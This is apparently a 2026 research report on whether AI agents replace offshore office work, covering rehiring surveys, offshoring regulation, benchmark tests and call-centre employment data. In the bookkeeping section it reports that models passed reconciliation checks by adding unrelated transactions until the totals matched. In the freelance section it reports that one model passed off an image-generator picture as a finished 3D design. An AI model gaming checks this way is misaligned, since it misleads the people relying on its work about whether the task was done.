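SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing job candidates and staff, commissioned a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain in June and July 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of the Americans and 13 per cent of the Britons surveyed said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back.

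The American figure is not a believable estimate of how often this happens. Nineteen per cent of American workers would be more than 26 million people, but Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI job cuts in the tens of thousands. Some respondents may have blamed AI for an ordinary layoff, or counted any change to their job. SHL also asked about invitations, which may not have led to rehires.

Surveys of managers give more plausible results but often combine different outcomes. *The AI boomerang effect* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. A manager who regrets a layoff hasn't necessarily reversed it. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites a finding by the research firm Forrester that 55 per cent of employers regretted laying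 people off for AI.

Few companies had made cuts in customer service because of AI that they could reverse. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 per cent had reduced their staff because of AI. Most had kept the same number of people and were serving more customers. In an earlier Gartner poll (2025), 95 per cent planned to keep human agents. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 without cutting staff to match.

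Gartner also expects half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts to rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. But it expects only 30 per cent of the employees laid off because of AI to need rehiring by 2029. Both forecasts can be right, because a company that cuts 100 jobs and restores ten counts as one that rehired. The share of companies that rehire will therefore nearly always make AI look worse than the share of jobs restored does.

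Forecasters disagree about who will get the jobs that come back and how much those jobs will pay. Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more, and in SHL's survey 51 per cent of returning workers wanted a substantial pay rise. Forrester predicts that employers will quietly refill half of the jobs cut in AI layoffs, but offshore or at much lower wages. If Forrester is right, a company could replace an American call centre worker with an AI agent, find that the agent fails, and then hire someone in Manila.

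### What a reversal predicts

The reason a firm brings work back is a better guide to what happens next than the amount it brings back. JPMorgan and GM took back whole functions because new managers wanted control of them, so neither decision is much evidence about whether outsiders could do the work. Dell and Klarna were responding to particular customers or kinds of problem, and moved only that work back to other people. Partial reversals like these should be more common with AI agents, because a firm can give an agent one type of call and keep another without negotiating a new contract for each.

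AI reversals should also be less permanent. Santander's Indian supplier had eight years to improve, while its wage advantage shrank. A firm that took refund disputes away from an AI agent in 2025 can test a much better model on them in 2026, often at a lower price. In the rule for using agents, a failed attempt means the chance of a usable result, p, was too low for that task at that time. The failure is weak evidence about p a year later, unless a better model can't fix the cause, such as unwritten rules or customers who insist on dealing with a person.

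Failure can still cause long delays. Trained staff leave, and a company embarrassed by one failure may wait longer before trying again. Employment forecasts based on announced AI job cuts should therefore allow for some of the cuts being reversed. On Gartner's estimate, 30 of every 100 would be.

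## How regulation slowed offshoring and what it does to AI agents

No law required Dell, Santander or Klarna to change course. Governments have mostly set conditions on private firms sending office work abroad, such as a client's signature or checks on the supplier, and have rarely forbidden it. The effect of these conditions on the pace of offshoring is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same industry without them. The best available check is whether the work kept growing after each rule was introduced.

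### Rules on work sent abroad

Tax returns have the most specific rule. Under section 7216 of the US tax code, a paid preparer who knowingly or recklessly discloses a client's return information without authority commits a crime. Since 2009 the regulations have required the client's written consent before an American preparer sends that information abroad, even to a colleague in the same firm. The preparer must also hide the client's Social Security number unless both offices meet data security standards. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had already told its members to inform clients before giving confidential information to any outside supplier, foreign or domestic.

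The duty to inform clients may have contributed to the suppliers' missed targets in 2005, but it didn't stop the trade, which roughly tripled between 2004 and 2006 by consultants' estimates. The effect of the consent rule is harder to judge because there are no good counts from around 2009. Offshore accounting grew again in the 2020s with the rule fully in force, which suggests that the rule mainly adds a form for clients to sign each year. It could still deter a firm that would rather not discuss offshoring with its clients.

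In 2002 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, told them that hiring a foreign supplier did not reduce their responsibility for the work. They had to investigate the supplier, monitor it and make sure that examiners could see the records. Banks still became some of the biggest users of Indian back offices. The requirements probably lengthened each negotiation and raised the cost of supervising suppliers, but their effect is hard to see in the industry's growth figures.

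The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and cable companies, also holds them responsible for their suppliers. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), the FCC recounts a 2015 settlement with AT&T over call centre staff in three foreign countries who had sold customer information that criminals needed to unlock stolen phones. AT&T appears to have continued offshoring after the settlement, since the same document quotes a customer's complaint about reaching a foreign person on every call.

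European privacy law restricts sending personal data outside Europe. A company may send it if the EU has approved the destination country's protections, or if the company and the recipient sign contract clauses written by the EU. India and the Philippines had no such approval while their industries were growing, so European clients relied mostly on contracts. In 2020 the EU's highest court also required companies sending data abroad to check whether foreign law would undermine the clauses. India's software and service exports still grew by 9 per cent a year over the next five years, with Europe as their second-largest market.

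Privacy law can restrict offshoring to China as well as add paperwork. In 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could view European users' data remotely, and ordered the company to suspend the transfers if it didn't comply within six months. TikTok appealed. The regulator counted viewing a record from another country as a transfer, and offshore call centres depend on that kind of access.

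Laws stopped offshoring most clearly in public contracts. After a contractor moved a New Jersey welfare call centre to India, the state had the calls brought back, and in 2005 it passed a law requiring work on state service contracts to be done in the United States, with some exceptions. The overall effect of such laws was small because only some states passed them and private clients supplied most of the demand for Indian call centres.

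Licensing rules kept only the last step of accounting work in the United States. State laws allow only licensed firms to issue an audit report, and the preparer with primary responsibility for a federal tax return has to sign it. Neither rule prevents someone in India from doing the earlier work. Hundreds of thousands of returns went to India and came back to an American accountant, who reviewed and signed them. Clients therefore still paid American rates for the review, however cheap the preparation became.

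### The American proposals

Three proposals in Washington would go much further than these rules. None was law at its latest recorded status.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (S. 2495 and H.R. 4954) | Loss of federal grants and loans for firms that move call centres abroad; right to reach a person in the US | Senate bill in the Commerce Committee since 29 July 2025; House bill introduced 12 August 2025 |
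| FCC onshoring rules | Cap on calls that phone, cable and satellite TV companies answer abroad | Proposed 26 March 2026; public comments filed; not adopted as of 10 November |
| HIRE Act (S. 2976) | 25 per cent tax on payments abroad for services to US consumers | In the Senate Finance Committee since 6 October 2025; still listed as introduced in August 2026 |

The Senate sponsors of the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) are Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican. The tracking site wtfvote.us still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. Like the HIRE Act, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

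Proposals similar to the call centre bill have failed before, according to Inquirer Plus. John Kerry introduced a bill in 2003 that would have made call centre staff disclose their location, and LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB2495* lists a 2024 predecessor of the present bill.

*Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), a summary from Gallego's office, describes the penalties for moving call centre work abroad. An employer would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before the move, and would go on a public list. Listed firms could not get new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years. A firm with an existing award would pay back 8.3 per cent of it each month, or almost all of it in a year. Call centre work on federal contracts would have to stay in the country. These penalties would hurt a firm that depends on federal money, but a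 retailer with no grants would lose little except its reputation. The Philippine columnist Chanco (2026), in *Serious threat to BPO industry*, argues that the labour savings from offshoring far outweigh the lost grants and loans.

The FCC's plan covers fewer companies but restricts them more directly. It would limit the share of customer calls a company makes from or answers at foreign centres, and the FCC is asking whether 30 per cent is the right limit. Staff in the United States would have to handle anything involving passwords, Social Security numbers, or bank or card details. Foreign staff would have to say at the start of a call where they were, and transfer the call to the United States on request. Companies could not make transferred callers wait longer than people who reached an American centre directly.

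The FCC may not have the legal power to do this. Five telecoms trade groups argued that it doesn't, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later claimed that no commenter had seriously defended the agency's authority. Opponents also dispute the premise that foreign centres give worse service. In filings quoted by the National Law Review, one service contract company with more than 90 million customers reports higher satisfaction scores for its offshore centres than for its domestic ones. These companies have money at stake and chose which figures to submit, but the FCC relies heavily on individual complaints, which are no better for comparing foreign and domestic centres.

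Companies can respond to a regulator before it makes any rule. Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers* reports that Charter, a cable company, promised to bring Cox's call centre jobs to the United States. The FCC approved Charter's $34.5 billion merger with Cox the month before it voted on its offshore call centre proposal. A company that needs a regulator's permission for something else has a reason to make such a promise, though the timing doesn't prove that this one helped win approval.

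The HIRE Act has the least support. Its sponsor, Bernie Moreno, tried to pass an earlier version without a recorded vote in September 2025, but Democrats blocked it, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno. The accounting firm EisnerAmper found that the bill had no cosponsor or House companion. An expert quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Outsourcing Bill Catches Tax Community's Attention* thought its best chance was to be included in a Republican budget bill before the 2026 fiscal year ended, a deadline that has now passed. PolicyRisk, another tracker, had recorded no progress by August. The bill's text in the U.S. Congress' *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025) would tax payments made after 31 December 2025, a start date that has also passed.

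### Which rules apply to AI agents

Rules about who is responsible for work apply to AI agents much as they do to foreign suppliers. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay compensation. Banks likewise remain responsible for work their suppliers do with AI agents.

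Responsibility for an AI agent is harder to manage when the agent belongs to the outsourcing company's own supplier. In *AI agents*, Mottau and McNamara advise clients of outsourcing companies to settle who pays for an agent's errors and to require a record of its decisions. They warn that outsourcing companies often try to pass the AI vendor's terms on to the client, which can weaken protections the client has negotiated. A client that relied on an old outsourcing contract might discover the problem only after an expensive mistake.

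Licensing rules also still apply to AI agents, since software can't hold an accountant's licence. In the rule for agents, a required human review sets a minimum for v, the time spent specifying and checking the work as a share of the time the task originally took. If a proper review takes 15 per cent of the original time, the agent can never save more than 85 per cent, even if it is free and always right. Signing without reading the work would avoid the review time, but the signer would still be liable.

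Rules that depend on work or data crossing a border mostly don't apply when the agent runs on servers in the client's country. New Jersey's ban on foreign labour doesn't obviously prevent a contractor from using software that runs in Ohio, so agents may be able to do public work that offshore suppliers could not. European clients can avoid many data-transfer problems by choosing a vendor with European servers, though the TikTok decision suggests they should also ask whether the vendor's staff outside Europe can see the data.

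Under Section 7216, keeping tax data in the United States avoids the consent required for sending it abroad. But an American preparer who passes data to another preparer in the country without consent can rely on the usual exception only if the second preparer makes no substantive decisions about the tax. An AI agent that copies figures from a scanned form seems to meet that test, but deciding whether an expense is deductible is the kind of work the exception was not written to cover, so firms may ask for consent as a precaution.

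Other rules are new because they concern AI itself. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. In December 2025 Spain passed a law that entitles customers of large companies to speak to a person, and gave the companies a year to comply. The Keep Call Centers bill would impose both requirements in America. Customers could ask at the start for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States, whether an AI agent or a worker abroad had answered.

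Disclosure alone costs almost nothing, but a right to a human could be expensive if many people use it. If an agent would save 78 per cent on each call it attempts, and 40 per cent of callers ask for a person before it has done anything, the saving across all calls falls to 47 per cent. AnswerConnect, which sells human answering services, told the FCC that 83 per cent of 6,000 adults it surveyed preferred a person, CX Dive reports. Some of them may still accept an agent when the alternative is a queue.

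Gartner (2026) predicts that regulation of AI will raise the volume of human-assisted customer service by 30 per cent by 2028. It reasons that customers who have a right to speak to a person will ask for one by default, so companies will have to keep staff or rehire them, possibly at higher pay. The press release doesn't give the baseline or the calculation, and the forecast relies on rules that are still proposals in the United States.

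The effect of a 30 per cent increase in human work depends on how much work agents have already taken. If agents handle 40 of every 100 calls, the increase raises the human share from 60 calls to 78 and reverses almost half of the automation. If agents already handle 80, it raises the human share only from 20 to 26. In both cases, customers would slow the replacement of staff even though the agents remained just as capable.

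### Whether limits on offshoring speed up automation

Limits on offshoring make foreign workers more expensive or unavailable, and a firm can replace them with Americans or with software. The HIRE Act could shift that choice. In the earlier example of a task that costs $100 at home, the client pays an Indian worker $25 and spends $35 on its own staff's time to specify, check and redo work, so it saves 40 per cent.

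The HIRE Act would add a 25 per cent tax to the foreign payment and stop the client from deducting either the payment or the tax from taxable profit. At the 21 per cent federal corporate tax rate, a deductible dollar costs a profitable company 79 cents after tax, so a home worker who costs $100 before tax costs $79. The Indian worker costs $31.25, which is the $25 payment plus the new tax, and the client's own staff time costs $27.65 after tax, for a total of $58.90. The saving from offshoring falls from 40 per cent to about 25 per cent.

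An agent from an American vendor would escape the tax. If it needed the same specifying and checking as the Indian worker, it would have to produce usable results 52 per cent of the time to match that worker, down from 67 per cent without the tax. Some agents that are not yet worth using in place of offshore staff would become worth using as soon as the tax took effect.

The FCC's cap could have a similar effect. A phone company whose foreign staff answer 60 per cent of its calls could meet a 30 per cent limit by hiring Americans to take half of those calls, or by giving them to an AI agent if the FCC counts calls answered by software in the United States as domestic. AnswerConnect told the FCC that most businesses would choose AI. The head of Sanas, a speech-AI company, also said the rules would push firms towards automation, according to Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center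 Onshoring Initiative*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, though their interests differ. The Communications Workers of America, a union that supports bringing the jobs home, said in a statement quoted by Fierce Network that AI agents threaten the same jobs, so the response must include a right to a human representative.

Farming offers better evidence. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican seasonal farmworkers, partly to raise Americans' pay. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found no measurable rise in farm wages in the states that lost the most workers. Growers switched to machines where suitable ones existed, as with tomatoes, and grew less of some crops where they didn't. By analogy, limits on offshoring should speed up automation most for simple calls that AI agents already handle well.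 For difficult calls, companies would have to hire at home, pay the extra cost or offer less service.

The Keep Call Centers bill would weaken this effect by giving customers the same right to speak to an American whether software or a foreign worker answered. But its financial penalties apply only to moving work abroad. A company that closed a call centre in Texas and replaced it with an AI agent would keep its grants, while one that moved the jobs to Manila could lose them.

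Proposed rules may affect clients' decisions even if they never pass. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) suggests that clients may be postponing expansion in the Philippines because of the bill and the FCC's plans, and calls for studying this effect separately from automation. The two effects are hard to separate in employment figures, because a client that delays hiring in Manila for fear of new rules may try an AI agent while it waits.

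## Controlled tests of AI on the kinds of work that were offshored

A client choosing between an outsourcing firm in Manila and an AI agent needs to know how often the agent's work is usable (p in the adoption rule) and how much staff time goes into briefing it and checking the result (v). Tests measure p fairly well but rarely measure v, because the researchers usually write the instructions and mark the results themselves. Offshoring failed more often because of problems with instructions and checking than because of the work itself, so it matters who wrote the instructions and checked the results in each test.

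### Call centres

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), tested an AI assistant that helped call centre workers rather than replaced them. It followed 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered chats for a large American software company. The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during the chat, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

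Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour, so each issue took about 13 per cent less labour. The newest and least skilled workers gained roughly 30 per cent. The most experienced got slightly faster, but the quality of their work slipped a little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

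In this study the customer described the problem and a person checked every message before it went out, so the results can't show what would have happened without that check. The AI was also a very early model by today's standards. The effect on new staff may be more useful for a forecast than the average effect, because a tool that shortens training helps the supplier in Manila compete.

In a later experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent in place of the recruiter, or a choice of the two. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent higher 30-day retention than the human interviews. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent chose the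 AI. About 5 per cent of those who got the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it, and about 7 per cent of AI interviews had technical problems.

This is strong evidence that AI can hold a long phone conversation to a professional standard. But human recruiters still assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. A job interview is also easier to automate than a customer complaint, because the employer sets the questions, the applicant wants to cooperate, and the interviewer doesn't have to resolve a problem such as a refund. Klarna's figures are closer to ordinary customer service, but they have no comparison group.

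### Bookkeeping

The field evidence on accounting also concerns people working with AI. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week, moved about 8.5 per cent of their time from data entry to other work, and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. AI use was not randomised, so some of the difference may reflect which accountants chose to use it. The accountants knew the clients and reviewed the AI's entries, as they would have with a preparer in India.

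*Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), by the accounting software company Penrose, tested whether AI models could close a real software company's books each month for a year without an accountant. Penrose wrote the instructions, built in automatic reconciliation checks, and compared the results with a human accountant's books. Accuracy for the two best models at the time, Claude 4 and Grok 4, was above 95 per cent in the early months but had fallen below 85 per cent by the end of the year. Some other models stopped before finishing a single month.

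The errors grew because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances. Models also sometimes passed a reconciliation check by adding unrelated transactions until the totals matched. A client who checked only whether the books balanced would have missed this, much as a client of an offshore supplier can miss a problem by checking only the measures in the contract.

A high monthly success rate can be too low for this kind of work. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of closing any one month correctly has only a 54 per cent chance of getting twelve in a row right. At 99 per cent a month, the chance is 89 per cent.

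The models Penrose tested are several generations old. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now include long accounting tasks that use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on them. In Mercor's companion test of multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 per cent and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5. Those scores suggest that the 2025 results understate what agents can do with a set of books today, but they don't show whether a current model would still be accurate in month twelve.

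### Freelance projects

The broadest test of remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which the research group Scale Labs and the non-profit Center for AI Safety built from jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 of the projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects include 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633. The index leaves out work that needs contact with the client, such as customer service, so it can't be used to forecast what happens to call centres.

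The agent gets the client's written brief and files. For each project, three human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
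| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 20.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from a comparison by Anthropic that Hinchcliffe (2026) reproduces in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this result alone establishes that the newest model can do work that AI could not do before.

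Some of the rise up to July came from a better set-up. At launch, the testers let an agent spend up to $30 per project. By July they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Clients can use the same set-up, so the higher scores are still a fair guide to the results they could get.

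The spending limits show that the agent's price can matter, although the earlier examples of the adoption rule put it at only 2 per cent of the worker's. Suppose instead that an agent with a 41.3 per cent success rate spends $150 on every project. That is 24 per cent of the average fee. If success doesn't depend on the fee, the client saves about 18 per cent, not counting the cost of writing briefs and checking files. On a $200 project, $150 is 75 per cent of the fee and the client loses money. Fable 5.2 may well cost less than this per project, and a client could use it only for the kinds of work it does well. At launch, the few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

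Clients can't use a project's size to judge whether it suits an AI agent. The Center for AI Safety found that July's models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models finished some code and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager who used to test new offshore suppliers on small jobs before giving them large ones would learn less by doing the same with an agent.

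The index is also a little unfair to the agents because it compares their work with work that a professional had already delivered successfully. It leaves out the cases where a client hires a stranger on Upwork and gets something unusable. On the other hand, a freelancer can ask the client to explain an unclear sentence in the brief.

Checking the work was hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to open the files and assess whether a client would accept them, and tuned it until its results matched those of human evaluators on older models. On newer models, its pass rates were much higher than the human evaluators': 17.9 per cent against 6.3 for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 per cent against 8.3 for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

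For one bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A checker could catch this only by opening the model in the right program and examining its geometry, which takes much the same skill as building it. A firm with no designer on staff may therefore be unable to check design work, whether an agent or someone in another country did it.

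### Tasks that need context

The brief for each freelance project contains nearly everything the worker needs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this index and two similar tests. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful in practice, but warn that the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI can take over a whole profession.

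The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own office work. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the agents had to find the relevant background themselves. Epoch's staff set the tasks and graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In February a senior researcher at Epoch had tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them.

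*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November follow-up by Hong (2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test comes closer than the freelance index to what a new offshore team faces, because much of the difficulty is in working out what the organisation wants. However, Epoch is a small research organisation and hardly typical of the firms that send work offshore.

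The 65 per cent is a share of the points on a marking scheme, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks were ready to use. The two measures can differ widely. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The top scorer, Gemini 4 Carbon, earns 77.4 per cent of the points but passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. An employer who receives work that is three-quarters right still has to find the errors, which for a bank reconciliation could take as long as redoing it.

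Progress also looks different depending on whether work is scored by points or by passes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI improved steadily across many kinds of task at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is compatible with the leap on the freelance index, because if the quality of every project rises gradually, many can go from nearly acceptable to acceptable within a few months. Clients would see little benefit until the work became acceptable, and a lot soon after.

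### Software

Tests of programming have the clearest standard, because a project either accepts a change to its code or doesn't. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an AI's change is good enough to merge into a real open-source program. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The test's designers set the task and mark the result, which a company's own programmers would otherwise do.

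List prices are a poor guide to what such work costs. Opus 5.5 charges half as much as Fable 5.2 per unit of text, but at its highest setting it cost an average of $12.82 per task. Fable got nearly the same score for $6.72 at a lower setting. At its own highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 and scored lower than it did one setting down. A programmer who spends half an hour reading and rejecting a $6.72 change has probably cost the firm more than the change did.

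*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports results from real tasks that the company's researchers gave its agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The researchers specified the tasks themselves and know better than almost anyone what an agent can do, so a bank's accounts department would probably choose tasks less well. The rise may understate the agents' improvement, since people tend to hand over harder tasks as agents get better.

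The average also covers different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs (watching a model while it learns) and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If specifying and checking a task take a quarter of the time needed to do it by hand, even a free agent saves 54 per cent of the labour on monitoring and none on writing the serving code.

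OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is more than most companies pay any office worker. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and its researchers use agents for work they would never have had time to do. Still, it isn't safe to assume that an agent always costs a tiny fraction of a salary.

The most striking results of 2026 came from projects with no control group. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one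 engineer did most of this with support from a team, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both projects show that the work is possible, but neither had a second team do the same job by hand for comparison. Companies also rarely write about the rewrites they abandon. Both companies have an interest in the result, because GitHub sells Copilot and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

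Rewrites suit agents unusually well. The old program shows in detail what the new one has to do, so nobody needs to write a long specification. Checking is also easier, because engineers can run the same tests on both versions. They could hardly have checked Bun's rewrite any other way, because it averaged almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer can read. A new program for a client who isn't sure what it should do has neither advantage.

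Agents' skill at software work that can be tested against an existing version is a concern for the outsourcing industry. Many American companies first worked with Indian programmers on year 2000 repairs, which were this kind of work because the client could test the repaired version against the old one.

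## Employment in the outsourcing industry since AI arrived

If AI agents are replacing office workers quickly, outsourcing companies should be among the first to lose staff. They do the office work that suits agents best, and a client can end a contract without laying off its own employees.

### Predictions that the industry would disappear

K Krithivasan, who runs the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), made one of the earliest predictions in April 2024. The Australian Financial Review's *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024), a reprinted Financial Times interview, reports that he expected "minimal" need for call centres in as little as a year. He was more hesitant in CX Today, where he described "an ideal phase" in which software would predict a customer's problem and fix it before the customer rang. He didn't think the technology was there yet,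 but said it was "maybe a year or so down the line".

In July 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some areas of the job market would be "just like totally, totally gone". He gave customer support as an example but did not say in the quoted remarks when this would happen (Tangermann, *Fresh Customer Service Hell*). Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that "no one knows what happens next" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would displace jobs (Sellers, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, 2026).

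In February 2026, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said that IT services and BPO companies would "almost completely disappear" within five years (Mattoo, 2026, *IT, BPO services will disappear in five years*). A day later, Business Today's *Vinod Khosla warns AI could completely wipe out India’s IT outsourcing industry* (2026) quoted him as saying that outsourcing could be "gone by 2030".

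Krithivasan's forecast had failed by the spring of 2025 if he was predicting employment, but he may only have meant that the technology would be ready. Altman's forecast has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. Khosla's can still come true, but employment would have to fall by an average of 37 per cent a year for 90 per cent of the jobs to go in five years.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

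The actual decline is much slower. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that the world's call centres employ 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. That works out to a fall of roughly 2.2 per cent a year up to June 2026, when the data end. Revelio compared headcount at the end of each of 70 quarters, starting in early 2009, with headcount a year earlier, and found a fall only in the latest eight. The decline began in high-income countries, and the most recent quarter had the steepest drop so far.

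In the Philippines the industry kept growing in 2025, but more slowly than the contact centre companies' association had expected. The association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, about 60,000 more than in 2024, according to Newsbytes.PH. In May 2025 BusinessWorld reported that the association had forecast 80,000 to 100,000 new jobs for the year, after about 110,000 in 2024. The association expects about 50,000 new jobs in 2026.

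The two organisations count different things. Revelio, which sells workforce data, builds its estimates largely from people's online career profiles and adjusts for those who don't have one. This lets it compare countries, but the adjustment matters a lot where few call centre workers keep a profile. Some people are also slow to update their profiles after losing a job. The Philippine association represents employers and has an interest in reporting good news. Its total also includes back-office work, so a Filipino who moves from answering calls to processing medical claims might drop out of Revelio's count but stay in the association's.

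The association's count may also include people who have no work, because Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports allegations that the American company TTEC put at least 1,500 call centre workers on floating status, and says about 400 employees of the Indian firm Wipro were also on it. These numbers are small next to 60,000 new jobs, but companies there rarely announce layoffs, so there may be more cases.

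Even without these problems, both counts could be right. The research firm Cavell, quoted by Sellers, estimates that the world had 15.3 million contact centre agents in 2025. Suppose there were 15 million a year earlier and the total then fell by 2.2 per cent, or 330,000. If the Philippines added 60,000, the rest of the world would have lost 390,000, about 2.9 per cent of its jobs. The Philippine share of the total would have risen from 10.8 to 11.5 per cent.

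Official American figures are consistent with this. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent, to 2,595,750 in the year to May 2025. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a vendor's blog post, gives the same total but overstates the drop as more than 218,000, probably because it compares two different official series.

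But a shift from rich countries to poor ones can't be the whole explanation, because Revelio finds that call centres in middle-income countries have also stalled or declined since ChatGPT's launch. The Philippines may be gaining at the expense of other low-wage countries. Jamaica's industry, for instance, is trying to win back 10,000 jobs, according to Sharma (2026), in *QA*.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is making the offshore industry grow. He argues that when AI makes each customer contact cheaper, companies pay for more of them, much as Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* that Slok cites ten years of rising Philippine employment and falling unemployment in India and the Philippines.

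This could be happening, and Philippine contact centre executives ranked AI third among their sources of growth, after existing clients and new ones. But Slok's figures are weak evidence. Most of those ten years came before companies used AI agents, and growth in Philippine outsourcing jobs slowed from 8.2 per cent in 2023 to about 4 per cent in 2025. National unemployment rates are also too broad a measure. The Philippine industry employs fewer than 2 million of the country's roughly 50 million workers, so if a tenth of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

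### The Philippine target for 2028

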